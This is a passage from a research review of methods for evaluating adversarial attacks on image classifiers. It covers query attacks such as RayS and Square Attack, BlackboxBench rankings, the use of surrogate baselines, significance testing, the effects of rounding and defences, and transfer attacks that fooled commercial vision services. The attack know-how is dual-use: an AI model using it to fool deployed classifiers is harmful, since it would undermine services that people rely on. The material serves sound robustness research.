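3. Estimate the direction $\hat v$ from the labels of nearby pictures.
4. Take a step in that direction, shortening it if necessary so that the label stays wrong.
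5. Run another binary search towards the original, which ideally reaches the boundary at a closer point, and return to step 3.

*RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) replaces the gradient estimate with a search over directions that move every colour value by the same amount, up or down. The attack starts with all values moving up. It then reverses the change for one block of values at a time, first the whole picture, then each half, each quarter and so on, and keeps a reversal if the boundary is closer in the new direction.

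RayS saves most of the queries with a quick check. Suppose the best direction so far reaches the boundary at a distance of 0.10. RayS first tries a new direction at exactly 0.10. If the victim still returns the correct label, RayS drops the direction after one query. If the label is wrong, it searches between 0 and 0.10 to locate the boundary to within 0.001, which takes about seven more queries.

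The ADBA attack of Wang, Zuo and colleagues compares two new directions without searching for the exact boundary along either one. It looks for a distance at which one direction fools the victim classifier and the other does not. In one version, a comparison takes four queries on average.

### What a query count leaves out

Suppose attack A succeeds on every picture with a mean of 500 queries, and attack B succeeds on 90% of pictures with a mean of 300. B looks cheaper, but its mean leaves out the 10% of pictures on which it failed. If both attacks had a limit of 10,000 queries and each failure counts as 10,000, B's mean becomes

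$$0.9 \times 300 + 0.1 \times 10{,}000 = 1{,}270$$

The usual practice of averaging queries only over successes therefore makes an attack look better when it fails on hard pictures. This happened when Andriushchenko and colleagues compared Square Attack with SimBA, another random search, in ℓ2 tests on an undefended Inception v3. The last row below is calculated from their figures.

| Measure | Square Attack | SimBA |
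|---|---|---|
| Failures within 10,000 queries | 7.1% | 35.5% |
| Mean queries, each attack's own successes | 1,100 | 651 |
| Median queries, each attack's own successes | 385 | 564 |
| Mean queries, pictures on which all three tested attacks succeeded | 352 | 647 |
| Mean queries, failures counted as 10,000 | about 1,730 | about 3,970 |

Square Attack appears to need 69% more queries than SimBA when each attack's mean is taken over its own successes, as is usual, but it needed 46% fewer on the images on which both attacks succeeded. The order also reversed on ResNet-50, where Square Attack averaged 616 queries and SimBA 582 on their own successes, but 287 and 563 on the shared ones.

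Both corrections have a weakness. The shared pictures are the easier ones, so a comparison on them doesn't measure an attack's ability to solve hard pictures. Counting each failure as the full query limit includes the hard pictures, but the limit is arbitrary. In the first example, B would still have the lower mean if each failure counted as fewer than 2,300 queries.

As with perturbation sizes, the median over all pictures doesn't depend on what number stands for a failure, as long as the attack succeeds on more than half of them. But the median can hide a long tail. An attack that succeeds on 51% of pictures in ten queries and never succeeds on the rest has a median of ten.

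Plotting the success rate against the number of queries avoids most of these problems. The median over all pictures is the number of queries at which the curve crosses 50%. If failures are counted at the query limit, the mean is the area between the curve and the 100% line, up to that limit. A reader can also look up the success rate for however many queries an attacker is able to make.

These curves can cross, too. Suya and colleagues compared RayS with BayesOpt, a label-only attack that uses a statistical model to choose each query. They limited BayesOpt to 1,000 queries and RayS to 10,000, following each attack's original paper. On an undefended Inception v3, BayesOpt had the higher success rate at low numbers of queries. But BayesOpt takes a lot of computing time, and RayS did far better when they plotted success against time instead of queries. An attacker who pays for each query might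 prefer BayesOpt, while one with unlimited access to the victim model would prefer RayS.

Label-only attacks are also difficult to compare because many of them start from an image that is already misclassified. They always have an adversarial example, but it may look nothing like the original. Researchers can fix a distance budget ε and count the queries needed to get within it, or fix the number of queries and measure the remaining distance from the original. An attack that gets closer quickly and then stalls can do well on the second measure but never get within the budget.

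### BlackboxBench

*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) is the largest test of query attacks under common conditions in this report. It implements 16 attacks that use the classifier's scores and 13 that use only its labels, all in one framework so that they differ only in their core steps. It uses the settings from the original papers where these existed.

| | BlackboxBench's query tests |
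|---|---|
| Undefended CIFAR-10 models | ResNet-50, VGG-19, Inception v3, DenseNet-121 |
| Undefended ImageNet models | ResNet-50, VGG-19, Inception v3, a ConvNeXt, ViT-B/16 |
| Pictures | 10,000 from CIFAR-10, 1,000 from ImageNet (one per class) |
| Budgets for the main ImageNet results | 0.03 under ℓ∞, 3 under ℓ2 |
| Query limit | 10,000 untargeted, 100,000 targeted |
| Target label | The class in the middle of the victim's own ranking |
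| Measures | Success rate, mean queries and median queries |

The main ranking covers one victim model, an undefended ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Among score-based attacks, MCG ranks first for both untargeted and targeted goals, with PRGF close behind. MCG and PRGF also use surrogate models. Among the attacks that don't, Square Attack is the best random search method and SignHunter is the best gradient estimation method.

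Among the label-only attacks, CISA, which also uses a surrogate, has the highest success rate and the lowest mean number of queries in all four combinations of norm and goal. RayS is the best label-only random search, even for targeted attacks. It did far worse in the targeted tests by Yuan and colleagues, but they gave it only 5,000 queries and, in their main comparison, no target picture. Zheng and colleagues allowed 100,000 queries and describe label-only attacks as starting from a picture that already gets the desired wrong label.

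Zheng and colleagues count queries only for successful attacks. This can't explain CISA's lead, because leaving out failures helps attacks that fail often, and CISA fails least. It could affect the order of the lower-ranked attacks, where an attack may have a low mean query count because it succeeds only on easy images.

Zheng and colleagues compare how hard different models are to attack by dividing the mean number of queries by the success rate. This does not correct the problem, since in the example with attacks A and B the ratio is 500 for A and about 333 for B, so B still looks better. Their finding that ConvNeXt and ViT-B/16 are harder to attack than ResNet-50 and VGG-19 is better supported, because most of the attacks need more queries and succeed less often on the first two models.

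The perturbation budget also affects how much the attacks differ. Zheng and colleagues varied it for the score-based attacks. At 32/255, NES succeeded on 79% of pictures and every other attack on 100%, so the success rate could no longer rank the others. At 1/255, the highest success rate was 31%, reached by MCG and also by Square Attack, which had no surrogate. The advantage from surrogates may therefore be small at the tightest budget, although rounded success rates don't measure the number of queries.

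For label-only attacks, Zheng and colleagues also plotted the distance from the original picture against the number of queries. CISA approached the original fastest at first, and RayS came close with few queries. OPT and Sign-OPT were still far away after many queries. The attacks ran under ℓ∞, but the plot uses mean squared error, which is closer to an ℓ2 measure. This probably makes RayS look worse than an ℓ∞ plot would, because RayS changes every value by the full amount.

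Zheng and colleagues then checked whether the results depended on which images they sampled. They took five random samples from ImageNet's validation set, each with one image per class for all 1,000 classes. The ranking of the attacks remained consistent, and their success rates and mean number of queries varied little between samples.

This result is expected, because with 1,000 independent pictures the standard deviation of a success rate cannot exceed about 1.6 percentage points. The standard deviation of the mean query count cannot exceed about 158 queries when each picture has a limit of 10,000. Results for single pictures varied widely, and some resisted every attack or needed very many queries. The test supports using 1,000 pictures to compare attacks on ImageNet, but it does not show that the ranking would hold on another dataset, model or budget.

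Baoyuan Wu, the benchmark's corresponding author, also helped invent MCG and CG-attack, another strong method that uses surrogates. CISA and PRGF come from other groups, so the advantage of using surrogates does not depend on Wu's own attacks. MCG's narrow lead over PRGF would be more convincing if an outside group reproduced it. The benchmark does not cover attacks from after 2023.

### A baseline without surrogates

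Comparing attacks that have different information can be misleading, as ODS-RGF shows. Tashiro and colleagues proposed this attack for a victim that returns all its scores. It builds on RGF, which, like NES, estimates gradients by trying random directions. ODS-RGF instead uses directions computed on surrogate models, chosen to change the surrogates' outputs in varied ways. These directions are more likely to affect the victim, so the attack wastes fewer queries.

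Tashiro and colleagues compared ODS-RGF with Square Attack, which uses no surrogate models. ODS-RGF needed far fewer queries, but the comparison does not show whether the attack used surrogates well or whether having surrogates is such an advantage that almost any sensible use of them would beat Square Attack.

Suya and colleagues tested this by giving Square Attack the same four surrogates as simply as they could. Their hybrid first computes adversarial examples on the surrogates and tries them on the victim, then runs Square Attack only on the images for which transfer failed. They kept the rest of the original set-up.

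| Attack | Uses surrogates | Success rate | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | No | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | Yes | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Hybrid of transfer and Square Attack | Yes | 100% | 117 |

The hybrid needed less than a tenth as many queries as ODS-RGF and succeeded more often. The size of the improvement is plausible. If a transferred example takes one query and each remaining picture takes Square Attack's usual 2,317, a mean of 117 means transfer succeeded on about 95% of pictures. The remaining pictures are probably harder than average and need more queries, in which case transfer must have succeeded on more than 95%.

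This result overturns the claim that ODS-RGF was the best attack for someone with surrogates and full scores. The directions from the surrogates might still improve RGF, or help on the few images on which transfer fails. Suya and colleagues call the experiment preliminary, and they had an interest in the outcome, since the hybrid follows an idea from Suya's earlier work. But that work appeared before ODS-RGF, so Tashiro and colleagues could have included a hybrid baseline.

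Every baseline should have access to the same information as the new attack. If the new attack uses surrogate models, the researcher should at least try a transfer attack first and then run the older query attack on the images where the transfer attack fails. If the new attack starts from an image of the target class, the baselines should have one too. When an older attack has no obvious way to use the extra information, a simple combination like the transfer and query hybrid is a better baseline than the original attack.

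The same caution applies to BlackboxBench's rankings. MCG and PRGF beat Square Attack, but unlike Square Attack, they had surrogates. The results are good evidence that surrogates help and that MCG uses them better than several other surrogate-based attacks in the benchmark, but they do not show that MCG would beat the hybrid of Suya and colleagues. CISA's lead over RayS has the same limitation.

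The recent papers on PARS-OPT and GuidedRay compare attacks at least partly under common conditions. Each includes a test that gives an older attack the same surrogates or a target image.

### Attacks that use less information

An attack that needs less information than the new one can also be a strong baseline. This matters when a service returns scores for only its top few classes. The restriction has little effect on untargeted attacks, because the correct class stays at the top, with its score visible, until the attack succeeds. A targeted attack is harder because the chosen class usually isn't among the top few at the start.

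When only some of the classifier's scores are visible, Ilyas and colleagues start from a picture of the target class. Their version of NES gradually moves this picture towards the original image while keeping the target class among the visible scores. Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack in a similar way, but found that NES's fixed rule for when to move closer did not work with it. They therefore relaxed the rule whenever ten steps in a row brought no progress.

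Suya and colleagues then tested NES and the adapted Square Attack with only the top class's score visible and a limit of 100,000 queries. The adapted Square Attack clearly beat NES as the number of queries grew. They also tested SignFlip, which uses only labels and keeps the target class on top throughout, and it beat the adapted Square Attack for most of the range. Without SignFlip, the comparison would have supported a claim that the adapted Square Attack was the best attack for this setting.

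Access to the score cannot be a disadvantage, because an attacker can ignore it. SignFlip's lead therefore means that the other two attacks used the score poorly. Suya and colleagues expect that a better attack could gain much from it. At 10,000 queries, the best label-only attack succeeded on about 20% of pictures, while attacks with access to all the scores succeeded on nearly all of them.

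## Tests that change one condition at a time

In a benchmark, researchers hold the conditions fixed and change the attack. They can also keep the attack fixed and change one condition, such as the test images, the settings, the way an image is saved or the victim model. If a small change in one condition moves the success rate by five points, a two-point lead over an older attack is weak evidence that the newer attack is better.

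### Sampling error

Suppose an attack fools a model on 500 of 1,000 randomly chosen images. Another 1,000 images would give a slightly different count. The usual 95% confidence interval, a range that contains the true rate in about 95 of 100 such experiments, is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the measured success rate and $n$ the number of images. With 1,000 images, this gives about ±3.1 points at a success rate of 50% and ±1.9 points at 90%. Halving the interval takes four times as many images. The 5,000 images in TA-Bench give ±1.4 points at 50%.

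The formula fails near 0% and 100%. If an attack succeeds on all 1,000 images, the formula gives a margin of ±0, although the true rate could be as low as about 99.7%. Scores of 100% and 99.8% are therefore too close to rank two attacks.

If researchers test two attacks on separate random samples of 1,000 images, both samples add error to the difference in success rates. When both rates are near 50%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about ±4.4 percentage points. Both samples also add error when researchers copy a baseline's success rate from a paper that used different images.

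### Wins and losses on the same images

Testing both attacks on the same images removes much of this error. On most images, both attacks succeed or both fail, which gives no information about which is stronger. McNemar's test therefore uses only the images on which they differ. If $b$ is the number of images that only attack A turns into adversarial examples, and $c$ the number that only attack B does, then

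$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

For two equally strong attacks, each of these images is like a coin toss, and $z$ falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 about 5% of the time. The same two-point gain on 1,000 images can be fairly convincing or quite unconvincing:

| Only A succeeds | Only B succeeds | A's lead | z | Chance of a gap this large between equal attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 2 points | 2.6 | About 1% |
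| 140 | 120 | 2 points | 1.2 | About 21% |

Calculating the coin-toss probability directly is better when the attacks differ on only a few images. With eight wins and two losses, $z$ is 1.9, which is almost significant, but equally effective attacks would produce a split at least that uneven 11% of the time.

A table of success rates does not give $b$ and $c$, but it does limit them. Their difference equals the difference between the two attacks' success counts, and their sum cannot exceed the sum of those counts. In the targeted ImageNet test described earlier, GuidedRay succeeded on 402 of 1,000 pictures and HSJA on 355. The value of $z$ could be anywhere from 1.7, if the two attacks never succeeded on the same picture, to 6.9, if GuidedRay succeeded wherever HSJA did. Publishing a file that records whether each attack succeeded on each picture would let readers calculate $z$ exactly.

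Large tables make false positives more likely. If a researcher makes 20 independent comparisons between equally strong attacks, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a significant difference at the 5% level. A new attack that significantly beats its baselines on two of 20 victim models may have done so by chance.

### Many images and few models

Testing on more images makes the result more precise for the models tested, but does not show whether it holds for other models. For example, L2T leads BSR by an average of one point on the seven unseen undefended victim models of Wang and colleagues, and more images would not show whether it also leads on others.

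| Victim | L2T | BSR | L2T's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 95.1% | 96.8% | −1.7 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 94.2% | 95.6% | −1.4 |
| Inception v3 | 90.7% | 90.8% | −0.1 |
| ViT | 63.2% | 54.3% | +8.9 |
| PiT | 80.6% | 79.9% | +0.7 |
| Visformer | 88.0% | 89.3% | −1.3 |
| Swin | 86.4% | 84.7% | +1.7 |

L2T wins on only three of the seven victim models, and without ViT, BSR would lead on average by a third of a point. Treating the seven as a random sample of models gives a 95% interval for L2T's average lead of about −2.5 to 4.4 points.

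The standard error of an average lead has roughly two parts:

$$\mathrm{SE}^2 \approx \frac{\tau^2}{M} + \frac{s^2}{MN}$$

Here $M$ is the number of victims, $N$ is the number of images, $\tau$ is how much the true lead varies between victims, and $s$ is how much the outcome varies between images. Increasing $N$ reduces only the contribution of $s$ to the standard error. For L2T and BSR, $\tau$ is about 3.6 points. If the two attacks differ on a tenth of the images, $s$ is about 32 points, and the standard error is 1.41 points. Using 100,000 images instead of 1,000 would reduce it only to 1.36 points, while using 28 victims with the original 1,000 images would reduce it to 0.71.

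The calculation is somewhat optimistic because researchers choose victims for convenience rather than at random, and because using the same images for every victim adds error that the formula leaves out. It also ignores the choice of surrogate. Wang and colleagues computed both attacks on ResNet-50 alone, so adding images or victims to that test could not show how the lead varies from one surrogate to another.

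### Easy and hard images

Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021) changed only the images in *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, a separate study from the one on near-miss labels. They again used 19,025 ImageNet images and seven undefended models. They ran PGD, MI-FGSM and the Carlini–Wagner attack on each model and tested the resulting adversarial images on the other six, giving 42 model pairs. Then they drew 1,000 of the images at random, 10,000 times, and calculated the transfer success for each draw.

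The highest and lowest draws differed by up to 12.5 points in success rate, 8/255 in average ℓ∞ perturbation, and 1.01 in average ℓ2 perturbation. Ozbulak and colleagues conclude that random sampling can lead to conflicting results.

The 12.5-point gap overstates how much results usually vary, because it separates the two most extreme of 10,000 draws. At a success rate near 50%, sampling error has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. The extremes of 10,000 draws usually lie almost eight standard deviations apart, so chance alone would produce a gap of about 12 points. Two random draws would differ by less than 4.4 points 95% of the time, which agrees with the stable rankings that Zheng and colleagues found with five random sets of images.

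Ozbulak and colleagues reduced the range to 7.6 points by leaving out the pictures that seemed easiest and hardest to attack. Much of that reduction may be an artefact of the smaller pool, because random draws from a smaller pool share more pictures. For a yes-or-no outcome, the spread between draws depends only on the success rate, the number of pictures drawn and the size of the pool, and the average success rate changed only slightly when they cut equally from the easy and hard ends.

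Choosing images non-randomly is riskier. Averaged over the three attacks, 1,743 pictures produced adversarial examples that transferred on more than 25 of the 42 pairs, while 585 transferred on fewer than five. Even without an attack, when Ozbulak and colleagues added uniform or Gaussian noise or changed the contrast, within a limit of 38/255, at least one model mislabeled 9,615 of the 19,025 pictures. The attacks had the same limit, so some of their successes on these pictures may owe little to the attack. At the more common limit of 16/255, noise would presumably change fewer labels.

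The model's scores partly predict which pictures are easy to attack. Ozbulak and colleagues divided the second-highest probability by the highest. A picture with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.45 has a ratio of 0.9, and one with 0.98 and 0.01 has a ratio of about 0.01. The correlation between this ratio and the number of successful transfers was between 0.42 and 0.58, depending on the attack. Zheng and colleagues found something similar for query attacks when they plotted the regions around individual pictures. The pictures that needed the most queries were far from the decision boundary.

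A researcher who keeps only confidently classified pictures will report lower success rates than one who samples from all correctly classified pictures. When two attacks are run on the same pictures, this selection affects both, though not necessarily equally. If one attack's success rate is instead copied from a paper whose pictures were easier to attack, the difference in pictures favors that attack.

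### Tuning and random starts

The best-known test of how much settings matter is in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019), where Brendel, Rauber and colleagues introduced the attack that later benchmarks call BB and compared it with PGD and Carlini–Wagner. In the fullest version of the test, they ran each attack five times at each of eight settings, with 1,000 steps per run, and kept the smallest perturbation found for each image across all 40 runs. They then repeated the test with parts of this effort removed.

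| Change | BB | Older attacks |
|---|---|---|
| One setting instead of eight | 4% worse | Similar for PGD and Carlini–Wagner |
| One setting and one run instead of five | 15% to 19% worse | Similar for PGD and Carlini–Wagner |
| The same setting for all models | No further loss | Carlini–Wagner a further 16% worse |
| Main setting far from its best value | Less than 15% change at 100 times too large or small | Carlini–Wagner almost 50% worse at 10 times |

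Repeated runs made more difference than extra settings because an attack with a random start gets a new chance at each image every time it runs. If it succeeds on a given image in 30% of its runs, it will succeed at least once in five runs 83% of the time. A paper that gives its own attack five starts and the baseline one may report a gain that the new method did not cause.

Five of the six models in these tests were defended, so the percentages may not apply to undefended ones. Extra starts probably help less when a single run already succeeds on nearly every image, and more when the perturbation budget is small enough that many runs fail.

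Marro and Lombardi's comparison with exact optima also casts doubt on the claim that BB hardly needs tuning. BB's excess over the optimum on CIFAR-10 was ten times as large with settings that included a learning rate 100 times smaller. Brendel and colleagues, who invented BB, had reported a change of less than 15% when they moved its main setting that far. The two tests used different networks and numbers of steps, so both results may be correct, but a baseline still needs tuning even if it is reputed to be easy to tune.

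In a newer test, Li and colleagues searched for the best combination of transfer attack methods. PGD, which uses a random start, usually did slightly worse than I-FGSM, which starts from the original image, so a random start does not improve every kind of attack.

Like Zhao and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues found that momentum attacks do best at ten steps and get worse with more. To find out why, they kept 50 steps and changed the step size of MI-FGSM and NI-FGSM. With a suitable step size, the attacks matched or came close to their ten-step results. For CWA, which has several step sizes, resetting the momentum to zero every few steps had the same effect. The attacks had therefore become worse because their other settings did not suit the larger number of steps. A comparison at 50 steps that keeps the ten-step defaults will understate their strength.

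Zheng and colleagues also varied only the perturbation budget, from 0.01 to 0.08 (about 2.6/255 to 20/255). The success rates of most transfer attacks rose at about the same pace, so their ranking changed little. The exceptions were FIA, NAA, DRA and IAA, which did very well at large budgets but lost more than the others at small ones.

The likely reason is that these four attacks try to change what the image appears to contain, which requires a larger budget. In one example, at a budget of 0.01, an attack called LGV made the model label a picture of a dam as a groyne, a similar-looking barrier on a shore, while the four attacks failed. As Zheng and colleagues raised the budget, IAA changed the label to a jellyfish and eventually to a bubble, and bubble-like patterns became visible in the picture. A paper that tests such an attack only at 16/255 therefore tests it only at a budget where it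 does best.

### From the attack to the victim's input

An adversarial example usually goes through several steps before the victim model classifies it. An attacker may save it as a file, and a service may resize and crop it. Many experiments skip these steps and give the model the attack's raw output.

Skipping the victim's own preprocessing modestly inflates an attack's measured success rate. In TA-Bench, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and ε = 8/255, restoring it cut I-FGSM's success rate from 13.84% to 12.21%, or by about an eighth. The drops were similar with other surrogates and attacks. A typical victim resizes the picture to 256 × 256 and then cuts out the central 224 × 224, which blends neighbouring pixels and discards the edges. The attacker does not know these details, so Li and colleagues advise resizing pictures to the surrogate's normal input size without cropping them. Preprocessing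 could also change the ranking of attacks, since DI, for example, trains its perturbations to survive resizing.

Saving the picture, which rounds every colour value to a whole number, can matter much more. If the original value is 120 and the attack raises it to 120.3, rounding to the nearest whole number restores 120 and erases the change. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DMS*, measured attack success on undefended ImageNet models after rounding. For six attacks, including I-FGSM, PGD and MI-FGSM, it was between 85% and 99%. For Carlini–Wagner, which looks for the smallest possible change, it was far lower:

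| Victim | Rounded to nearest | Decimals cut off | Rounded with the help of gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 24.6% | 82.0% | 97.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 27.2% | 79.0% | 98.1% |
| VGG-16 | 33.7% | 75.3% | 95.5% |

Cutting off the decimals probably works so much better than careful rounding because it makes some changes larger. If the attack lowers 120 to 119.7, cutting off the decimals gives 119, a change of 1 instead of 0.3. The last column shows the method that Zhu and colleagues propose, which uses the model's gradient to decide whether to round each value up or down, then changes further values by 1 if the attack still fails. This is closer to an additional attack than to a way of saving a file, so its high success rate does not mean that the original perturbations survived.

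The tables of Zhu and colleagues have no column for unrounded pictures, so the exact loss from rounding is uncertain. The contrast between Carlini–Wagner and the other attacks is still large enough to affect comparisons of minimum-norm attacks. Brendel and colleagues, for example, compared ℓ∞ attacks on an undefended ResNet-50 at a budget of 0.0006. BB reduced accuracy to 37.0% and PGD to 51.0%. But 0.0006 is about 0.15 of a colour step, so rounding to the nearest whole number would turn all of these adversarial examples back into the original pictures. BB's 14-point lead is therefore evidence that it searches better, but not that it poses a greater threat once images are saved.

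Rounding has little effect on transfer attacks, which use larger perturbations. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, the three ordinary ways of rounding (to the nearest value, down or up) changed an attack's average success over eight victims by at most 0.7 points. The gradient-guided method added about one point on average. Such small changes can reverse a near tie. With rounding to the nearest value, the SSA attack beat DANAA 79.1% to 78.6%, but with the gradient-guided method DANAA led 79.7% to 79.6%.

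The file format is a separate condition. Wang and colleagues accept both PNG, which keeps the rounded values exactly, and JPG, whose compression changes them again.

Wang and colleagues also warn about model weights, the numbers a network learns in training. Torchvision, a widely used library of ready-made models, now offers newer ResNet weights trained on more strongly altered pictures. They recommend the newer weights for being more robust but do not measure how much these weights change attack success. Two papers can both report attacks on "ResNet-50" but use different weights, so a fair comparison has to name the weights as well as the architecture.

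### From undefended to defended victims

The ranking of attacks on undefended models may change when the victim has a defence. DIM and TIM, the momentum versions of DI and TI, are the clearest simple case in Wang and colleagues' tables. DIM resizes and pads the picture, and TIM blurs the gradient. Everything else is the same, including the surrogate and the 1,000 pictures.

| Victim | DIM | TIM |
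|---|---|---|
| Seven undefended models, average | 50.9% | 31.1% |
| HGD, a network that removes perturbations before classification | 42.0% | 25.4% |
| NRP, another network that cleans the picture first | 58.3% | 56.6% |
| AT, an adversarially trained model | 41.4% | 41.7% |
| RS (randomized smoothing), which takes a vote over noisy copies | 28.8% | 32.5% |
| DiffPure, which adds noise and removes it with an image generator | 19.9% | 32.3% |

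DIM succeeds more often than TIM on every undefended model, by 12 to 26 points, while TIM succeeds more often on randomized smoothing and DiffPure. The DiffPure difference of 124 pictures is too large to be a sampling accident, since McNemar's $z$ would be 5.4 even if the two attacks never succeeded on the same picture. For randomized smoothing, the lowest possible $z$ is 1.5, but the true value is probably much higher because many of the counted errors are likely to be errors on the clean pictures, which count for both attacks. The two attacks are effectively tied on AT, with a difference of three pictures.

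Blurring probably explains the reversal. It spreads the perturbation over neighbouring pixels, and a broad, smooth pattern should survive added noise better than fine detail. Patch-wise I-FGSM, another attack in the same tables, fits this explanation. It also spreads part of its perturbation to the surrounding pixels. (Wang and colleagues abbreviate it as PI-FGSM, but TA-Bench uses that name for a different attack, based on momentum.) Patch-wise I-FGSM scores lower than VMI-FGSM on the undefended victims (38.7% vs. 54.6%), but higher on randomized smoothing (35.0% vs. 30.5%) and DiffPure (38.3% vs. 22.9%).

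Such reversals can occur even if strong attacks generally stay strong. The table below compares how all 19 untargeted transformation attacks rank on the seven undefended victims with how they rank on each defence. It gives the rank correlation, calculated from the success rates reported by Wang and colleagues. The correlation is 1 if the two orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Defence | All 19 attacks | The ten strongest on undefended victims |
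|---|---|---|
| HGD | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| NRP | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| AT | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| DiffPure | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| Randomized smoothing | 0.77 | 0.09 |

Across all 19 attacks, the ranking on undefended models predicts success against defended ones well. Success rates on undefended models range from 31% to 97%, and most of the attacks that are weak there are also weak against defenses. Among the ten strongest attacks, the ranking barely predicts success against AT, DiffPure or randomized smoothing. Rankings will therefore tend to carry over in a benchmark that mixes old and new attacks, but may not in a comparison of a few leading ones.

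The figures for ten attacks are rough, partly because MFI, which ranks tenth on the undefended models and second on randomized smoothing, has a large influence on them. If US-MM, which scores only 0.6 points lower on the undefended models, replaced MFI among the ten, the correlation for randomized smoothing would rise from 0.09 to 0.47. Sampling error also changes the order of attacks with similar scores, but it can't explain why MFI scores higher than SIA on randomized smoothing (44.7% to 32.1%) and lower on the undefended models (71.3% to 81.0%).

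OPS beats all 18 other transformation attacks, both on average against the undefended victims and against every defence. It does not always beat other kinds of attack. DRA, which retrains the surrogate, averages 88.2% on the undefended victims, below OPS's 96.5%, but it scores higher than OPS against adversarial training (70.8% to 60.9%) and randomized smoothing (85.7% to 69.4%).

Targeted attacks produce a far larger reversal. When the attacks had to produce a chosen label, L2T was much stronger than OPS on undefended models and almost useless against four of the five defences:

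| Victim | L2T, targeted | OPS, targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Seven undefended models, average | 77.6% | 23.7% |
| HGD | 86.8% | 70.0% |
| NRP | 2.7% | 48.8% |
| AT | 0.2% | 45.2% |
| Randomized smoothing | 0.0% | 36.3% |
| DiffPure | 2.9% | 39.1% |

OPS reached the chosen label almost twice as often on the adversarially trained model as on the ordinary ones. This result is unusual enough to need independent replication before anyone relies on it. L2T's failure against the four defences is easier to believe, because nearly all the other targeted attacks also fail against them.

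HGD behaves like an undefended model in all these comparisons. Defended models can differ from one another as much as they differ from undefended ones. If a paper tested HGD as its only defended victim, its ranking would appear to carry over to defended models, but it might not if the paper tested only DiffPure.

The surrogate also contributes to these differences. Zheng and colleagues tested attacks among ordinary and adversarially trained versions of three architectures. Adversarial examples transferred better between models with the same kind of training, which the researchers link to the range of fine and coarse detail that each kind of model responds to. An attack computed on an ordinary ResNet-50 is therefore at a disadvantage against an adversarially trained victim, and methods that alter the surrogate, as DRA does, may reduce that disadvantage.

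White-box attacks use no surrogate model, but whether their rankings on undefended classifiers hold on defended ones still depends on the defence. The attacks that Dong and colleagues tested kept their order on an adversarially trained model, while ALMA was no longer among the top-ranked attacks against a defence that hides useful gradients. Adversarial training makes the search harder for every gradient-based attack, whereas hiding gradients weakens some attacks much more than others.

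## Tests on commercial services and with human viewers

Most of the experiments described so far attack models that researchers can download, and use a norm to limit how much the picture changes. Tests on commercial services and with human viewers give reasons to doubt that an attack with a higher laboratory success rate is stronger against a real system, or that two attacks with the same budget are equally visible.

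### Four services in 2022

Google, Amazon and other companies sell image labelling as an online service. A customer uploads a picture and receives a list of labels with confidence scores, but learns nothing about the model or its training data. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) sent adversarial examples to four of these services: Google Cloud Vision, AWS Rekognition, Aliyun (Alibaba's service) and Baidu Cloud.

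Mao and colleagues started with 200 pictures, 20 from each of ten ImageNet classes, and trained many surrogate models on those classes, varying the architecture, depth and training. Combining the surrogates with nine attacks gave 180 settings and 36,000 adversarial examples. The perturbation budget was 0.1, or about 25/255, which is larger than the usual 16/255. The researchers could see faint noise in some pictures at this budget, and they describe the experiment as a stress test.

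A service's labels rarely match ImageNet's. For one picture of a baseball, AWS returned "Sports" at 91.7%, "Sphere" at 86.7% and "Baseball" at 78.9%. The top label isn't "baseball", but the answer is hardly wrong. Mao and colleagues therefore judged each response in steps:

1. For each class and service, they looked at the labels that the service gave to the original pictures and listed the relevant ones by hand.
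2. They ignored labels with low confidence. The threshold was 50% for Google and AWS, and 10% for Aliyun and Baidu, which attach low scores to many of their labels.
3. They counted a misclassification if no label on the list remained.
4. They counted a match if the response included a label for the wrong class that the surrogate had predicted.

A list that omits an acceptable label makes the attack look stronger, and one that is too broad makes it look weaker. The misclassification rates also include any pictures that the service would have mislabelled without an attack.

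The table gives misclassification rates. The first column averages over all settings with ResNet surrogates. The second is an estimate for FGSM, based on the assumption that its average advantage in Mao and colleagues' regression, about 7 points, was the same on every service. For the third, they moved every colour value up or down by 0.1 at random, and redrew the noise until it fooled a surrogate, up to 1,000 times.

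| Service | Average of nine attacks | FGSM (estimate) | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 30% | 39.1% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 26% | 36.7% |
| AWS | 7.1% | 14% | 16.5% |
| Aliyun | 6.4% | 14% | 25.4% |

Random noise did better than the average attack on every service, and apparently better than FGSM too. Mao and colleagues explain this by the ℓ2 size of the noise, which correlated with misclassification at above 0.8, compared with at most 0.41 for ℓ∞ size. This could explain why Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool, which keep perturbations small, did badly, but not the lead over FGSM, which also moves nearly every value by the full 0.1. Selection may explain that lead, because if the figures cover only noise that had already fooled a surrogate, the remaining pictures were probably easy to misclassify.

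Several findings from earlier laboratory studies did not hold on the services:

| Laboratory finding | Result on the services |
|---|---|
| FGSM transfers better than PGD, and PGD better than Carlini–Wagner | Held for misclassification |
| Simpler surrogates transfer better | Depth made no clear difference for ResNets, and VGG-16 beat both shallower and deeper VGGs |
| VGG surrogates transfer well and others mostly don't | No architecture was clearly best |
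| A larger logit lead for the wrong class helps | Often no improvement |
| Targeted attacks almost never transfer | Average match rates of 3% to 10% |

Unexpectedly, pretraining the surrogates on all of ImageNet lowered the misclassification rate by about 2 points but raised the match rate by about 2 points. Attackers who want any error may therefore need different surrogates from attackers who want a particular error.

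The choice of service alone explained about 64% of the variation in misclassification rates. Adding the attack to the regression explained another 24%, while the surrogate's depth and training explained very little. The choice of attack therefore mattered, but the success rate on one service is a poor predictor of the rate on another.

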